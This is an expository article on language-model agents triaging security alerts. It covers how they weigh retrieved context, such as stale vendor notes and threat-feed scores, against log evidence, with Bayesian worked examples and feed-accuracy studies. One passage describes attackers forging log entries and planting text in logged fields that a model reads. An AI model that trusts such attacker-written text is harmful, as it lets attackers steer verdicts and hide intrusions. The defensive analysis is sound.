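# Language models that trust retrieved context over contradicting log evidence in security alert triage

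## Security alerts, enrichment and conflicting evidence

In alert triage, a computer security analyst decides whether to close an alert as harmless or pass it on for further investigation. Language-model agents, programs in which a model chooses its own searches and tool calls, now do some of this work. Google says its triage agent had investigated more than 5 million alerts by June 2026 (TechInformed, *Google's SOC agent cuts alert review from 30 minutes to 60 seconds*).

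An agent that triages security alerts reads records of what happened on the machines and the network, along with background that people or tools have added, such as an IP address's reputation score or a note on who owns it. The background often explains the records, but sometimes the two point to opposite verdicts. The agent may then follow the background and write a confident, well-argued verdict that the records contradict. Evidence on when this happens is scattered, and much of it comes from tasks other than triage.

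Triage takes place in a security operations center (SOC), the team that watches an organisation's computers for attacks and responds to them. Its main tool is a security information and event management (SIEM) system, which collects logs from firewalls, servers and laptops and raises an alert when events match a rule. *Possibilities and limitations of using large language models (LLMs) for alert classification* (Rieger, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes how SOC analysts usually divide the work. Tier 1 triages alerts, tier 2 investigates what tier 1 passes on, and tier 3 looks for threats that no rule has caught and helps when tier 2 gets stuck.

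The two possible mistakes in triage have different consequences. Passing on a harmless alert wastes an analyst's time. Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* that a closed alert may get no further review. A false closure, which means closing an alert that belonged to a real attack, can therefore let the attack continue unseen.

### Why alerts need context

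Very few alerts come from successful attacks. *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, by Yang, Chen and colleagues, analysed 115 million network alerts from the SOC of a US supercomputing center between 2018 and 2022. The SOC received 24,000 to 134,000 alerts a day, and about 0.01% were related to a successful attack. At least 27% came from failed attacks. Another 49% were benign triggers, in which the rule correctly matched a suspicious event that had a legitimate explanation. Penetration tests, in which the center paid outside firms to attack it, accounted for 2.7 million alerts. The center runs an unusually open network, so the shares will differ elsewhere.

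In *99% False Positives*, Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) interviewed 21 practitioners from seven SOCs, who distinguished false alarms from benign triggers. A false alarm has no security event behind it and can result from a loosely written detection rule. A benign trigger is a true match that the organisation chooses to ignore, such as a vulnerable version of Java that an old system still needs. Better rules can reduce false alarms, but benign triggers are harder to remove because the log of a permitted action may look just like the log of a hostile one.

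A single piece of context can determine whether an alert needs investigation. In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) used a case from a working European SOC in which one machine had probed many others for open services, known as a port scan. The scan's 2,034 logged events over four hours had set off 15 alerts. The SOC's asset database, which lists machines and their roles, identified the source as the organisation's own vulnerability scanner. The researchers rated the case trivial for an analyst who has that entry and in need of investigation for one who does not. Such context is sometimes missing. Yang and colleagues found that the most persistent apparent attacker in their data, active on 573 days, was a scanner that a member of the SOC had set up as a test and never documented.

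Language models also need added context. In a small demonstration in *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), a model closed an alert about an odd-looking web client that turned out to be an automated system for building and testing software. The demonstration used six synthetic alerts, so it illustrates the purpose of added context but provides little evidence of its reliability.

### From alert to verdict

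*Experiences of Using Agentic AI to Fill Tooling Gaps* describes an agent that Banstola, Al Faisal and Ou built for a university security operations center (SOC), and gives the steps it took on a real alert. In a loop, the model chooses what information to look up, calls a tool and reads the result. A detector had reported an internal machine in contact with an outside server, under a signature for a backdoor called SteamCleanup.

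1. It searched the SIEM for network logs of traffic between the two addresses.
2. It looked up the server on VirusTotal, a service that pools the verdicts of many security engines. Seventeen of 95 engines flagged the domain name, and none flagged the numerical address.
3. It searched a second log store for the internal address of the machine behind the organisation's public one.
4. It used the logs of the system that hands out internal addresses to find the device's name.
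5. It looked up the device's owner in the staff directory.
6. It wrote a report with a verdict (probably compromised), the evidence and two recommendations: isolate the machine and block the server.

Steps 1, 3 and 4 fetched records of activity, and steps 2 and 5 fetched background. The report merged the two and described the domain as a "confirmed" control server, citing the 17 detections although 78 engines had not flagged it. Banstola and colleagues count the case as a success, and nothing in the logs they show contradicts the verdict. But the logs establish only repeated connections, and the interpretation that these were malicious comes from the signature and the reputation lookup.

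Commercial agents work similarly. Google Cloud's *Triage alerts with the Triage Agent* describes an agent that first assesses the alert's own details and ends the investigation if it classes the alert as low risk. Otherwise, it gathers evidence and background from several sources at once. According to Google Cloud's *Agentic Automation*, the agent then gives a verdict of true or false positive with a confidence score. Microsoft's *Security Alert Triage Agent* reaches its verdicts without step-by-step human input and records its reasons in natural language.

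In retrieval-augmented generation, a model answers a question using documents fetched when the question is asked. Security work makes this close to unavoidable, because one incident can produce millions of log entries, far more than a model can read. In *Retrieval-Augmented LLMs for Security Incident Analysis*, Cadet, Koh and colleagues (2026) compared models with and without retrieval on recorded malware incidents. Without retrieval, the models still named the infected machine but missed every malicious domain and control server. The retrieved text was mostly log extracts, so the result supports retrieval in general but does not show that outside notes or reputation scores help.

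### Raw evidence and enrichment

Logs and notes reach the model through the same tools, so raw evidence and enrichment have to be distinguished by their content. Raw evidence is a direct record of activity: log lines, process records, network flows or, in a code audit, the code itself. Enrichment is context that retrieval or a tool call adds to the alert, such as reputation scores, asset notes, threat reports and the verdicts of other tools. A rough test is whether the text would exist if the event had never happened. For example, a note about the owner of an address would still exist, but a flow record of two machines exchanging data would not.

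The test does not work for a detector's label, because the event triggers the label but the label is also an interpretation of the event. Another ticket from the university SOC was labelled "Possible SQL injection obfuscated via REVERSE function". SQL injection means inserting database commands into a web request. The agent treated the label and some VirusTotal detections as strong evidence, classed the traffic as malicious and recommended isolating the web server. An analyst then told it to look at the traffic itself. The request was for an image file with "Reverse(1)" in its name, and the agent changed its verdict to a likely false positive. The enrichment here was a false warning, a supplied statement that wrongly presents something as dangerous. Banstola and colleagues print a system prompt that instructs the agent to avoid overreliance on VirusTotal and to question whether signatures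 match the observed behaviour. Either they added that instruction after this ticket or it did not prevent the mistake.

A log line can also contain text written by an outsider. Web server logs commonly store the page a visitor requested and the name of the visitor's browser, and the visitor controls both. The Software Engineering Institute (SEI) at Carnegie Mellon University describes an attack in which a user submits text containing a line break, which splits one genuine log entry into two, the second of them forged. *Parser-Free Querying of Security Logs* (2026), which presents a tool that shows sample log lines to a language model, includes such attacker-influenced content in its threat model. The log entry is raw evidence that a request arrived, but any statement in the request's text is an unverified claim by whoever sent it.

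Logs that no attacker has tampered with also have gaps and errors. The US standards agency NIST warns in its *Guide to Computer Security Log Management* that log sources often record only the fields treated as most important, and that a machine with a wrong clock writes wrong timestamps. Yang and colleagues studied 11 successful attacks, and for two of them they could not recover alerts cited in the incident reports because log entries were missing. The SOC also merged repeated alerts to save space, and the merged version of a large scan left out the list of machines the attacker had probed. An agent that searches such logs and finds nothing has learned little, because an empty result shows only that this particular search found nothing, as Tsegai and colleagues point out.

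Raw evidence can therefore mislead. Its advantage over enrichment is that it concerns the event in question, whereas a reputation score or asset note concerns an address or machine in general, as of some earlier date.

### The backup-vendor alert

In an invented case, a word processor on a finance department workstation starts a script with an encoded command, which a reader of the log cannot understand without decoding it. The workstation then contacts the outside address 203.0.113.45 every 60 seconds. The raw evidence for these events is a process record and a set of network flows. The agent looks up the address and retrieves a 14-month-old note that lists it as belonging to an approved backup vendor.

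Suppose the vendor has since given up the address and an attacker now rents it. The script came from a malicious document, and the infected machine is connecting to the address to get instructions. The agent has none of this information and might write the following verdict.

| Sentence in the verdict | What it rests on | Rests on the note alone? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. "A word processor on a finance workstation started a script with an encoded command." | The process record; the asset database for "finance" | No |
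| 2. "The workstation then contacted 203.0.113.45 every 60 seconds." | The network flows | No |
| 3. "This address belongs to our approved backup vendor." | The note | Yes |
| 4. "The regular interval reflects scheduled backup traffic." | The flows supply the interval; only the note makes it backup traffic | Yes, for the explanation |
| 5. "The encoded command is part of the backup client." | A guess from the note; the agent never decoded the command | Yes |
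| 6. "The activity is legitimate. Close the alert as a benign trigger." | Sentences 3 to 5 | Yes |

Only the first two sentences are still supported without the note, and they would make a reasonable opening for a report that passes the alert on. The other four look like separate reasons but all depend on the note. Sentence 3 copies the note accurately but omits its date. Sentence 4 treats the regular connection interval as evidence for one explanation, although it fits both. Yang and colleagues used regular connection times as a sign that a bot, not a person, was behind an attack, but backup software also runs on a schedule. The interval shows that a program is making the connections, but not whose program it is.

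Sentence 5 is the weakest because it goes beyond anything in the note. Even if the vendor still held the address, that would explain only where the traffic went, not why a word processor started the script.

The note in this story is stale context, a statement that was true when written but no longer applies. It is also a false assurance, a supplied statement that wrongly presents something as safe, and it leads to a false closure. The agent could have checked the note by decoding the command, looking up the current holder of the address, or comparing the amount of data sent with what a backup would need. Google says its own agent can analyze command lines and reconstruct process trees, which show which program started which. An agent that still could not decide could abstain, leaving the alert to a human without giving a verdict.

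The logs still don't prove an attack, because an administrator might have written a clumsy macro that really does start a backup. How much the note should lower suspicion depends partly on how often such notes go out of date.

### Three kinds of conflict

The survey *Knowledge Conflicts for LLMs* (Xu, Qi and colleagues, 2024) classifies disagreements like this one by where the conflicting information comes from.

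In a context-memory conflict, the text a model is given disagrees with what it learned in training. For example, a model may have learned that one company owns a block of IP addresses and then receive a current registry entry that names another. In an inter-context conflict, two pieces of text in the input disagree with each other. Xu and colleagues attribute these conflicts to misinformation and to searches that return both outdated and updated documents. In an intra-memory conflict, the model has learned inconsistent information, so it answers the same question differently when the wording changes. *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026) attributes this mainly to contradictions in the training data. In triage, the model would give different verdicts on the same alert when the alert was described differently.

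The backup-vendor alert is mostly an inter-context conflict, because the process record, the flows and the note are all in the model's input. The model could not have learned in training what this workstation did this morning. *Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents* (2026) also classes a related case, a clash between an agent's stored memories and its written procedures, as an inter-context conflict.

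Training still matters, because the model needs general knowledge to recognize that the logs are suspicious. The note and the logs can both be true, since a vendor can own an address that a workstation contacts every minute. They support different verdicts only to a reader who knows that word processors seldom have good reason to start encoded scripts. Many of the experiments that Xu and colleagues survey use plainer contradictions, such as a passage in which the researchers have swapped one name for another. A model that notices two different answers to one question may still miss a conflict that it has to infer, so the results of those experiments may not carry over to triage.

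### Faithful and wrong

Context faithfulness is how closely an answer follows the supplied text, whether or not that text is true. It is easy to confuse with correctness because the two coincide in many tests. Sun, Bai and Dredze, in *Task Matters*, observe that earlier work on context-memory conflict concentrated on answering questions about a passage, which assumes that the model should always rely on the passage. Under that assumption, any departure from the text is an error.

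The assumption works when a model's memory is out of date and its documents are current, but fails when the documents are false. Xu and colleagues find that proposed remedies therefore conflict, with some making models follow the context more closely and others making them less likely to accept it. They call blind faithfulness to either context or memory undesirable. The backup-vendor note complicates this because it was once accurate and nobody planted it, so a model checking for deliberate falsehoods would not flag it.

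A program that checked each sentence of the false verdict against the input would accept the first three. It might flag the fifth, but a more careful model could omit that sentence and still close the alert. To reach the correct verdict, which is to escalate the alert, the model must give little weight to a sentence it was given as fact. The word "faithful" is also ambiguous here, since closing the alert is faithful to the note and escalating it is faithful to the process record.

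Telling the agent to distrust all enrichment would not solve the problem. In the port-scan case, following the asset database gives the right answer, and an agent that ignored it would send every scheduled scan to a human. In the other case, believing a stored note about an address lets an attacker in. Whether the agent should believe a note depends on whether the note is still true, which the agent cannot tell from the note itself.

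## How far a contradicting note should change a verdict

An agent can estimate how much weight a note deserves even when it cannot tell whether the note is still true. Deference means shifting the verdict towards a supplied claim that the model has not checked. This is sometimes correct, but it becomes over-trust when the verdict shifts further than the claim justifies. Probability theory offers a way to calculate how large a shift is justified.

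### Bayes' rule in odds form

The odds of an attack are the chance that an alert belongs to an attack divided by the chance that it does not, so a 1% chance means odds of 1 to 99. Bayes' rule updates the odds by multiplication:

final odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio of the logs × likelihood ratio of the note

The prior odds express how common attacks are among alerts of this kind, before anyone reads the details. Ignoring them is called the base-rate fallacy. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (Erbacher, 2022) revisits Stefan Axelsson's argument from 2000 that effective intrusion detection needs a low false-alarm rate as well as a high detection rate. If the prior is the 0.01% share of successful attacks that Yang and colleagues found, the chance of an attack is only 2% even when the logs are 200 times as common in attacks as in harmless activity.

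The likelihood ratio of the logs is how often such logs appear in attacks divided by how often they appear in harmless cases. If they appear in 60% of attacks and 0.3% of harmless cases, the ratio is 200. The note also has a likelihood ratio. A ratio below 1 lowers suspicion, a ratio above 1 raises it, and a ratio of 1 means the note is irrelevant.

The multiplication is valid only if no evidence is counted twice. For example, if the prior already reflects the detection rule that raised the alert, the ratio for the logs must exclude that rule's match. The ratio for the note should also be estimated from alerts with similar logs, because a vendor note may be good evidence about regular traffic in general but weaker evidence about regular traffic that began when a word processor started an encoded script.

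### The backup-vendor alert in numbers

In this example, where all the numbers are invented, 1% of alerts of this kind belong to attacks, and the process record and network flows are 200 times as likely in an attack as in a harmless case, a likelihood ratio of 200. A recently checked vendor note turns up in 1% of attacks and 40% of harmless cases, so its ratio is 1/40. Over 14 months, vendors give up addresses and attackers rent them, so a note that old turns up in 20% of attacks and still 40% of harmless cases, which makes its ratio 1/2.

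| Evidence | Odds of an attack | Chance of an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Prior only | 1/99 | 1% |
| Prior and logs | 1/99 × 200 = 2.02 | 67% |
| With a fresh, reliable note | 2.02 × 1/40 = 0.05 | 5% |
| With the stale note | 2.02 × 1/2 = 1.01 | 50% |
| With three copies of the stale note, wrongly counted as independent | 2.02 × 1/8 = 0.25 | 20% |

The same note about an address should change the verdict a lot if someone checked it last week, but only a little if it is 14 months old. An agent that lowers its estimated probability of an attack from 67% to 5% because of the old note has trusted it too much, but making the same change because of the recently checked note is not over-trust, even if the alert later turns out to be an attack.

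### Copies of the same note

The error in the last row is easy to make because one record often reaches an agent by several routes. For example, an asset database may feed an internal wiki, and a summary tool may read both. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) states more generally that messages from agents that share a document collection or upstream tool can carry much less independent information than their number suggests. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) describes risk scores that add up several signals as a common production approach. Such scores have the same weakness if the signals share an origin.

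*Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) measured how models handle reports with correlated errors. It used 2,976 artificial problems, each with a hidden yes-or-no fact and two sources that issued three reports apiece. Any single report was right 65% of the time. The researchers varied how strongly the errors within a source were correlated and gave the models all the parameters, so each problem had an exact answer. With full correlation, the second and third reports from a source add nothing. With a correlation of 0.3, three agreeing reports are worth 1.7 independent ones.

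Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol came within 0.001 of the exact probability in all but one or two of the problems, so strong models can do this arithmetic when they have the numbers. Claude Haiku 5.5, running without extended reasoning, gave three fully correlated reports the weight of 2.9 independent ones, and the open-weight model Gemma 3 27B gave them the weight of 5.5. In an exploratory follow-up, the researchers withheld the exact parameters and described the correlation only in words, and the two strong models matched the full-information answer in fewer than half of the cases. Triage is closer to the follow-up because nobody tells an agent how closely two feeds are related.

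Telling a model to count each source once can reduce or increase its error, depending on whether the reports are correlated. When the reports were fully correlated, the instruction cut Haiku's mean squared error from 0.031 to 0.001. When they were independent, it raised the error of Opus and Sol from almost zero to 0.044, because it made them discard good evidence.

The instruction also works only if someone can recognize a copy. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (2026), which studies news reports, found that when text-similarity models compare other reports with an original, independent accounts of the same event score nearly as high as rewrites. Shared mistakes are a better clue. The statistical method in *Data Fusion* (2015) estimates a higher probability of copying when two sources share more false values. Two asset lists with the same misspelled vendor probably have one origin, whereas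 a correct address on both lists may come from separate checks.

### When closing costs less than a review

Whether to close an alert depends on the cost of a mistake as well as the probability of an attack. Suppose a missed attack costs 100 times as much as a review. Closing an alert with a 5% chance of being an attack then has an expected cost of five reviews, while passing it on costs one. Closing is cheaper only when the chance is below 1%, so even the fresh note does not justify closing the backup-vendor alert. The note's ratio would have to be below 1/200, low enough to cancel the log evidence completely. Counting eight copies of the stale note as separate evidence would wrongly bring the combined ratio below that threshold.

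Chowdhury and Tanvir (2026), in *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage*, give a general form of the threshold. An alert should go to a human when the chance of an attack is at least C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN), where C_FP is the cost of passing on a harmless alert and C_FN is the cost of closing a real attack. Costs of 1 and 100 give 0.99% rather than 1% because the formula includes the cost of a review only when the alert is harmless. They also simulated an over-cautious habit of passing on only alerts scored at 70% or more. An analyst with that habit would close the backup-vendor alert, at 67%, before seeing any note.

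The threshold requires calibrated probabilities, meaning that about 5% of the alerts scored at 5% are attacks. Some systems instead use a written instruction to reflect that missing an attack is worse than raising a false alarm. Tsegai and colleagues instruct the model making the final decision to call an alert a false positive only if the evidence affirmatively explains the activity as benign or the alert's content shows no sign of an attack. A stale vendor note could satisfy the first condition because it supplies a benign explanation, so the instruction protects better against thin evidence than against a plausible but outdated explanation.

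The conclusion about the backup-vendor alert changes with the invented numbers. Each row below changes one of them and leaves the others alone.

| Change | Chance with fresh note | Chance with stale note | Which note justifies closing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.8% | 50% | Neither |
| Logs only 10 times as common in attacks | 0.25% | 4.8% | Fresh |
| Prior of 0.01% | 0.05% | 0.99% | Fresh; stale by a hair |
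| Prior of 10% | 36% | 92% | Neither |
| A missed attack costs 10 reviews | 4.8% | 50% | Fresh |

Following a note is therefore right in many ordinary cases. The port scan in the asset-database example is like the second row, because a scan is weak evidence of an attack when the organisation runs its own scanner.

The threshold for passing an alert to an analyst also rises when the queue is full, because each extra alert delays the review of another.

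### Why a fixed rule fails

Following a note is right in some rows of the table and wrong in others, which suggests that no fixed instruction to trust or distrust context can work in every case. Pham and Tran (2026) prove a version of this in *Don't Pick a Winner*. They study context-memory conflict, in which retrieved context contradicts the model's own memory, and not the inter-context conflict between a note and a log.

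A right answer scores +1, a wrong one −1 and an abstention 0. A rule that always repeats the context averages 1 when every context is right and −1 when every context is wrong, and its average rises linearly with the share of contexts that are right. If the model's memory is right 60% of the time, a rule that always answers from memory averages 0.2 regardless of the contexts. Repeating the context therefore scores higher only when more than 60% of contexts are right. Someone who knew that share could switch rules at 60% and never do worse than either rule alone.

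In general, a fixed rule's score follows a straight line as the share of right contexts changes, while the best achievable score follows a convex curve that no such line rises above. A fixed rule can be optimal for some shares, but it scores below the best achievable at any others. The proof assumes that deployments differ only in how often the context is right, so that right contexts look the same in every deployment, and so do wrong ones. An attacker who plants notes can break that assumption by changing what wrong contexts look like.

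A large gap between the note's verdict and the logs' verdict is a reason to investigate, but it is not evidence about which to believe. AdaCAD, an existing method, uses the size of a disagreement to set how much a model trusts its context. It compares the model's predictions for the next word with and without the context, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of the distance between two probability distributions. The larger the divergence, the more AdaCAD amplifies the context. But the divergence is symmetric, so swapping the two distributions leaves it unchanged. It can therefore have the same value whether the context is wrong and the model's memory right or the reverse, and in Bayes' rule its likelihood ratio for which side is right is 1.

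### The GRACE test and the proposed method

Pham and Tran tested these claims on GRACE, a benchmark that keeps a question fixed and changes only the facts supplied with it. The facts come from Wikidata, a public database, and each question appears in four versions:

- The clean version supplies the correct facts.
- The broken version lacks a fact needed for the answer.
- The wrong-branch version replaces the needed facts with false ones.
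- The competing version contains both the correct facts and the false ones.

The evaluation covered thirteen methods on 675 questions with two fairly small open-weight models, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B and the older Llama-3.1-8B. The score was the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. No existing method did well on both clean contexts, which contain correct facts, and wrong-branch contexts, which contain false ones. With Qwen, an ordinary prompt that allowed the model to use both the context and its memory scored 70.5 on clean contexts and −63.9 on wrong-branch contexts. Astute RAG, which relies more on memory, scored −8.4 on wrong-branch contexts but only 40.1 on clean ones.

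AdaCAD's results were consistent with the symmetry argument. On wrong-branch contexts, its average weight was nearly the same when Llama's own answer was right (0.345) as when it was wrong (0.343). On the 267 wrong-branch questions that Llama could answer unaided, it answered wrongly 20% of the time with the ordinary prompt and 70% with AdaCAD. AdaCAD scored highest of all methods on clean contexts, since amplifying a correct context helps.

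The proposed method supplies the terms that a fixed rule leaves out:

1. The model writes down what it knows about the question as short factual statements. It does this six times, on the idea that it will repeat what it knows and vary what it guesses.
2. A small trained network estimates the chance that each statement is true and attaches a matching hedge, such as "I believe".
3. The model reports separately what the context says and what it knows, and whether they conflict.
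4. A trained classifier estimates the chance that each candidate answer is right. It adjusts the answers taken from the context for how often contexts are right in this deployment, a number that the user supplies. If no answer exceeds 50%, the system abstains.

The adjustment in step 4 is Bayes' rule again. The researchers trained the classifier on data in which a quarter of contexts were right, or odds of 1/3. If the user enters 90%, or odds of 9, the system multiplies the odds of every context-based answer by 27, which is 9 divided by 1/3.

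Across all four versions, the system scored 45.3 with Qwen and 35.0 with Llama, compared with 29.4 and 27.5 for the best existing methods. The researchers also mixed clean and wrong-branch contexts in different ratios and told the system the true ratio. With Qwen, it beat the best existing method by about 26 points when a quarter of the contexts were right. When 99% were right, following the context was close to optimal, and the lead shrank to a statistically insignificant 1.5 points.

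Results on other data were mixed. On ClashEval, where 89% of documents contain altered facts, the system with Qwen beat ten of eleven methods and tied with Astute RAG. With Llama, it did worse than a method that ignores the document, and its confidence averaged 49% for answers that were right 18% of the time. On questions about housing law, where the models had little prior knowledge, the Qwen system scored 2.0 and the ordinary prompt scored 11.4. An earlier version had also failed a preregistered test on two other question sets.

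The argument applies to triage better than the system does. The proof about fixed rules still holds if logs replace memory as the second source, but asking a model what it knows would not produce evidence about a particular workstation. The competing version of GRACE is the closest to triage because the conflict lies within the supplied text. There the system had no advantage over simply sampling several answers and picking the most consistent one (55.0 against 57.2 with Qwen, 48.9 against 49.2 with Llama). The system's 50% threshold for answering also assumes that a wrong answer does only as much harm as a right answer does good, which does not fit an alert where a false closure is as bad as 100 reviews.

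### Missing and contradictory evidence

An agent may put the chance of an attack at 50% because strong evidence points both ways or because it has hardly any evidence. In the first case it should find out which piece of evidence is wrong, and in the second it should gather more.

Hossain, Shayoni and Mridha (2026), in *EVIDENTIALRAG*, distinguish the two cases by leaving some belief uncommitted. A small model scores how strongly each retrieved passage supports each candidate answer. The system commits most of a passage's belief to one answer if the support is strong, and none if the passage is irrelevant. It then combines the passages pair by pair. When two passages support incompatible answers, it moves part of the conflicting belief, 60% by default, into the uncommitted share.

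Suppose the logs support "attack" with a belief of 0.8, the note supports "harmless" with a belief of 0.8, and each leaves 0.2 uncommitted. The conflict is the product of the two opposed beliefs, 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. After the system combines them, each verdict has 0.29 and the uncommitted share is 0.42. When that share is between 0.35 and 0.65, the system gives an answer that explains the disagreement, and when it is higher, the system abstains. Two irrelevant passages would leave everything uncommitted, so the system would abstain. Dempster's rule, the classical method of combining such beliefs, discards the conflict and rescales what is left. Here it would leave only 0.11 uncommitted, low enough for the system to answer as if the sources agreed.

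Hossain and colleagues tested the system on general question answering with Llama 3 models. On questions with ambiguous or contradictory documents, it made unsupported claims in 34.8% of responses, compared with 45.3% for the best existing method. It properly acknowledged the disagreement in 51.2% of cases, up from 35.2%, and abstained in 39%, up from 25%. Replacing its combination rule with Dempster's raised the rate of unsupported claims to 45.6%, which suggests that preserving the conflict accounts for much of the gain.

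The system treats every passage as equally reliable, so a note's age affects the result only if the small model happens to take it into account. The system also counts copies of a note as separate evidence. If it combined three copies of the vendor note first and the logs last, belief in "harmless" would rise to 0.51 and belief in "attack" would fall to 0.02. It would still report a disagreement, but one that strongly favoured "harmless". Evidential methods add a useful distinction to Bayes' rule but still require information about where each passage came from and how far to trust it.

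### When nobody knows the numbers

Triage teams rarely know any of these likelihoods, but rough estimates are enough if they show which side of the threshold an alert falls on. In the backup-vendor case, the alert stays open whether the note's ratio is 1/2 or 1/40, because closing it would require a ratio below 1/200. Putting guesses into a precise formula can still make them look more reliable than they are.

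A team can therefore vary its guesses and see whether the decision changes. *Attributing Sensor Deviations to Degradation, Weather, or Attack in Oilfield Digital Twins* (2026) did this with 144 combinations of costs and attack rates in a simulation of industrial sensors. A policy from the proposed family had the lowest cost in all of them, although the best variant differed. The overall score of Pham and Tran's system with Qwen on GRACE also changed little, staying between 43 and 45 as the assumed share of correct contexts rose from 10% to 50%. If the decision changes within the plausible range, the alert should go to a human or the agent should check the note.

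Past tickets can provide rough ratios, but attacks are too rare to support strong ones. Suppose a team has records of 30 attacks, none accompanied by a current vendor note. By the usual 95% bound, the true rate of such notes among attacks could still be as high as about 10%. If they appear in 40% of harmless cases, the strongest ratio the team can claim is 1/4. Establishing 1/200 would take about 1,500 attacks without a single such note. The records may also make the notes look more reliable than they are, since an attack that someone closed because of a note stays recorded as a harmless alert. Measured error rates of reputation feeds, and statistical methods for combining detectors' votes, can partly compensate for these limits.

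Telling a model how reliable each source is may not be enough to change its verdict. In *What Counts as Evidence?* (2026), three Qwen models with 27 billion parameters identified the source with the better record almost every time, but swapping the two sources' records changed the models' final choices by at most 4 percentage points. Other models responded much more, so a team would have to test its own model.

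A team can test the effect of an instruction without likelihoods. Shao and colleagues point out that it can run a model with and without the instruction on cases with known outcomes and compare the accuracy of the stated probabilities. The same comparison works for a vendor note. Some errors can be found even when the outcomes are unknown. Pasting the same note into an alert three times instead of once should not change the verdict, and changing the note's date from last week to 14 months ago should reduce its effect.

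## Measurements of wrong and outdated enrichment data

Trusting a note too much does harm only when the note is wrong, so the risk depends partly on how often enrichment is wrong. Researchers have measured this in some detail for reputation data, but much less for asset records. They checked the data against other data and did not give it to a language model, so they measured only how often a model could be misled.

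Much of the evidence concerns threat feeds, which are regularly updated lists of addresses, domain names or files that someone has linked to attacks. A feed produces a false warning when it lists something harmless. When a feed omits an attacker, a lookup tool or summary can give false assurance by reporting "not listed" as "clean".

### Attackers missing from the feeds

*Reading the Tea Leaves* (Li, Dunn and colleagues, 2019) compared 47 feeds of IP addresses and eight feeds of malicious files over almost eight months. The feeds included public lists, paid services and an exchange run by Facebook. The study measured coverage with a network telescope, a block of 16 million addresses that host almost nothing, so nearly all traffic to them is unsolicited. In three months, 20.7 million addresses scanned the telescope, and the scan feeds together listed 1.7% of them. Coverage rose to only about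 10% for scanners that probed more than 10,000 of the telescope's addresses in a day.

The telescope had also seen 85% of the addresses on the scan feeds, so a listing was good evidence that an address had scanned the internet. A missing listing was almost no evidence that it had not, since the likelihood ratio would be at least 0.98.

*Can Public IP Blocklists Explain Internet Radiation?* (Cossaro, Ravalico and colleagues, 2025) checked 50 public blocklists against four smaller telescopes between July and September 2024 and found a much higher figure. About 71% of 252,879 scanning addresses appeared at least once on a blocklist or on a list of known harmless scanners. The fortyfold difference from the older figure doesn't measure how much feeds improved, because Cossaro and colleagues first discarded about 95% of the addresses, mostly ones that had sent few packets, and their blocklists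 held 16.5 million addresses, compared with 425,286 on the older scan feeds.

Four of the 50 lists supplied most of the coverage, so an agent that queries only one or two lists could get coverage far below 71%. Even among the 2,509 most active addresses, 40% never appeared on any blocklist, although some of those may have been harmless research scanners.

Feeds also rarely list the same indicators. Li and colleagues found 73% of scanner addresses on only one feed. The share was over 97% for botnets, malware servers, exploits and spam. Paid feeds also overlap little. According to *A Case-Control Measurement Study of OSINT Source Effectiveness for Critical Infrastructure Defense* (2026), *A different cup of TI?* (2020) found that two leading vendors' indicators for the same threat actors overlapped by only 2.5% to 4%. *TIBlender* (2026) describes a system that collects indicators from social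 media. About 97% of its indicators were absent from each of two public feeds, though some may be wrong, since absence from a feed does not show that something is malicious.

An agent should therefore give little weight to an indicator's absence from a second feed. Agreement between feeds may also come from copying. Li and colleagues found that 93% of the addresses on one small list of password-guessing sources also appeared on a larger list, which had published most of the shared entries first. They could not tell whether the overlap came from copying or independent collection.

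Telescope results apply only partly to triage. A scanner contacts millions of machines, but a server that controls malware, like the one in the backup-vendor alert, may communicate only with its victims. A telescope would not record that traffic, so these studies give no coverage rate for such servers.

### Listings that come too late

Most of the scan feeds listed a typical address one to three days after the telescope first detected it, and one feed took almost nine days. In the 2024 data, the blocklists and the list of harmless scanners covered 82% to 85% of a day's addresses on the same day, about 90% within five days, and 91% to 92% after about 20 days. When both paid vendors listed the same indicator, the second listed it a month after the first on average.

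The delay matters most for domain names that exist only briefly. Sommese, Akiwate and colleagues (2024), in *DarkDNS*, identified 42,358 domains whose registration lasted less than a day. More than half disappeared within six hours. Blocklists flagged 5% of the domains, but 94% of those only after deletion, so about three in every thousand were flagged while they existed. The researchers infer from the quick removals that most were probably due to malicious use, but they did not establish this for each domain.

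Fast triage makes this problem worse. An agent that looks up an address a minute after the alert will find fewer listings than an analyst who looks it up the next day. Repeating the lookup later would find some of the missing listings, but it wouldn't help with domains that no list ever flags.

Blocklists can also remove an address too early. Among the most active addresses in the 2024 data, 1,182 were already on a blocklist when the telescopes first detected them. The lists later dropped 1,087 of these, and 605 of the dropped addresses eventually reappeared both on the lists and in the telescope data. A lookup between removal and return would have found no blocklist entry for an address that later resumed scanning.

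### Harmless and reassigned addresses

Nobody has a complete record of which addresses are malicious, so Li and colleagues counted entries that were almost certainly wrong or unusable. Of the 47 feeds, 33 listed at least one unroutable address, which no network could reach at the time, and in 13 feeds these made up more than 1% of entries. An unroutable address could not have completed a login attempt, for example. The researchers also found that 21 feeds listed addresses of popular websites, including GitHub and Dropbox. These counts give a minimum error rate because they miss less conspicuous harmless addresses.

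Some entries that look like errors are deliberate. In one paid spam feed, 79% of the addresses were unroutable, probably because some spam lists include whole ranges that criminals own, whether or not they are in use. An agent that receives only the label "malicious" cannot tell whether an address was listed because of an attack or because it belongs to such a range.

Cossaro and colleagues found that 27% of 12,725 known harmless scanner addresses were on at least one blocklist. Many belong to companies and researchers that catalogue internet-connected devices. Listing these addresses as scanners is accurate, but a reputation service that changes the label from "scanner" to "malicious" produces a false warning.

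Other entries become wrong when an address changes hands. Ramanathan, Hossain and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying the Impact of Blocklisting in the Age of Address Reuse*, studied 151 public blocklists for 83 days. They looked for two kinds of reuse:

- **Shared addresses** serve several users at once. The researchers found them by looking for multiple users of BitTorrent, a file-sharing network, behind one address.
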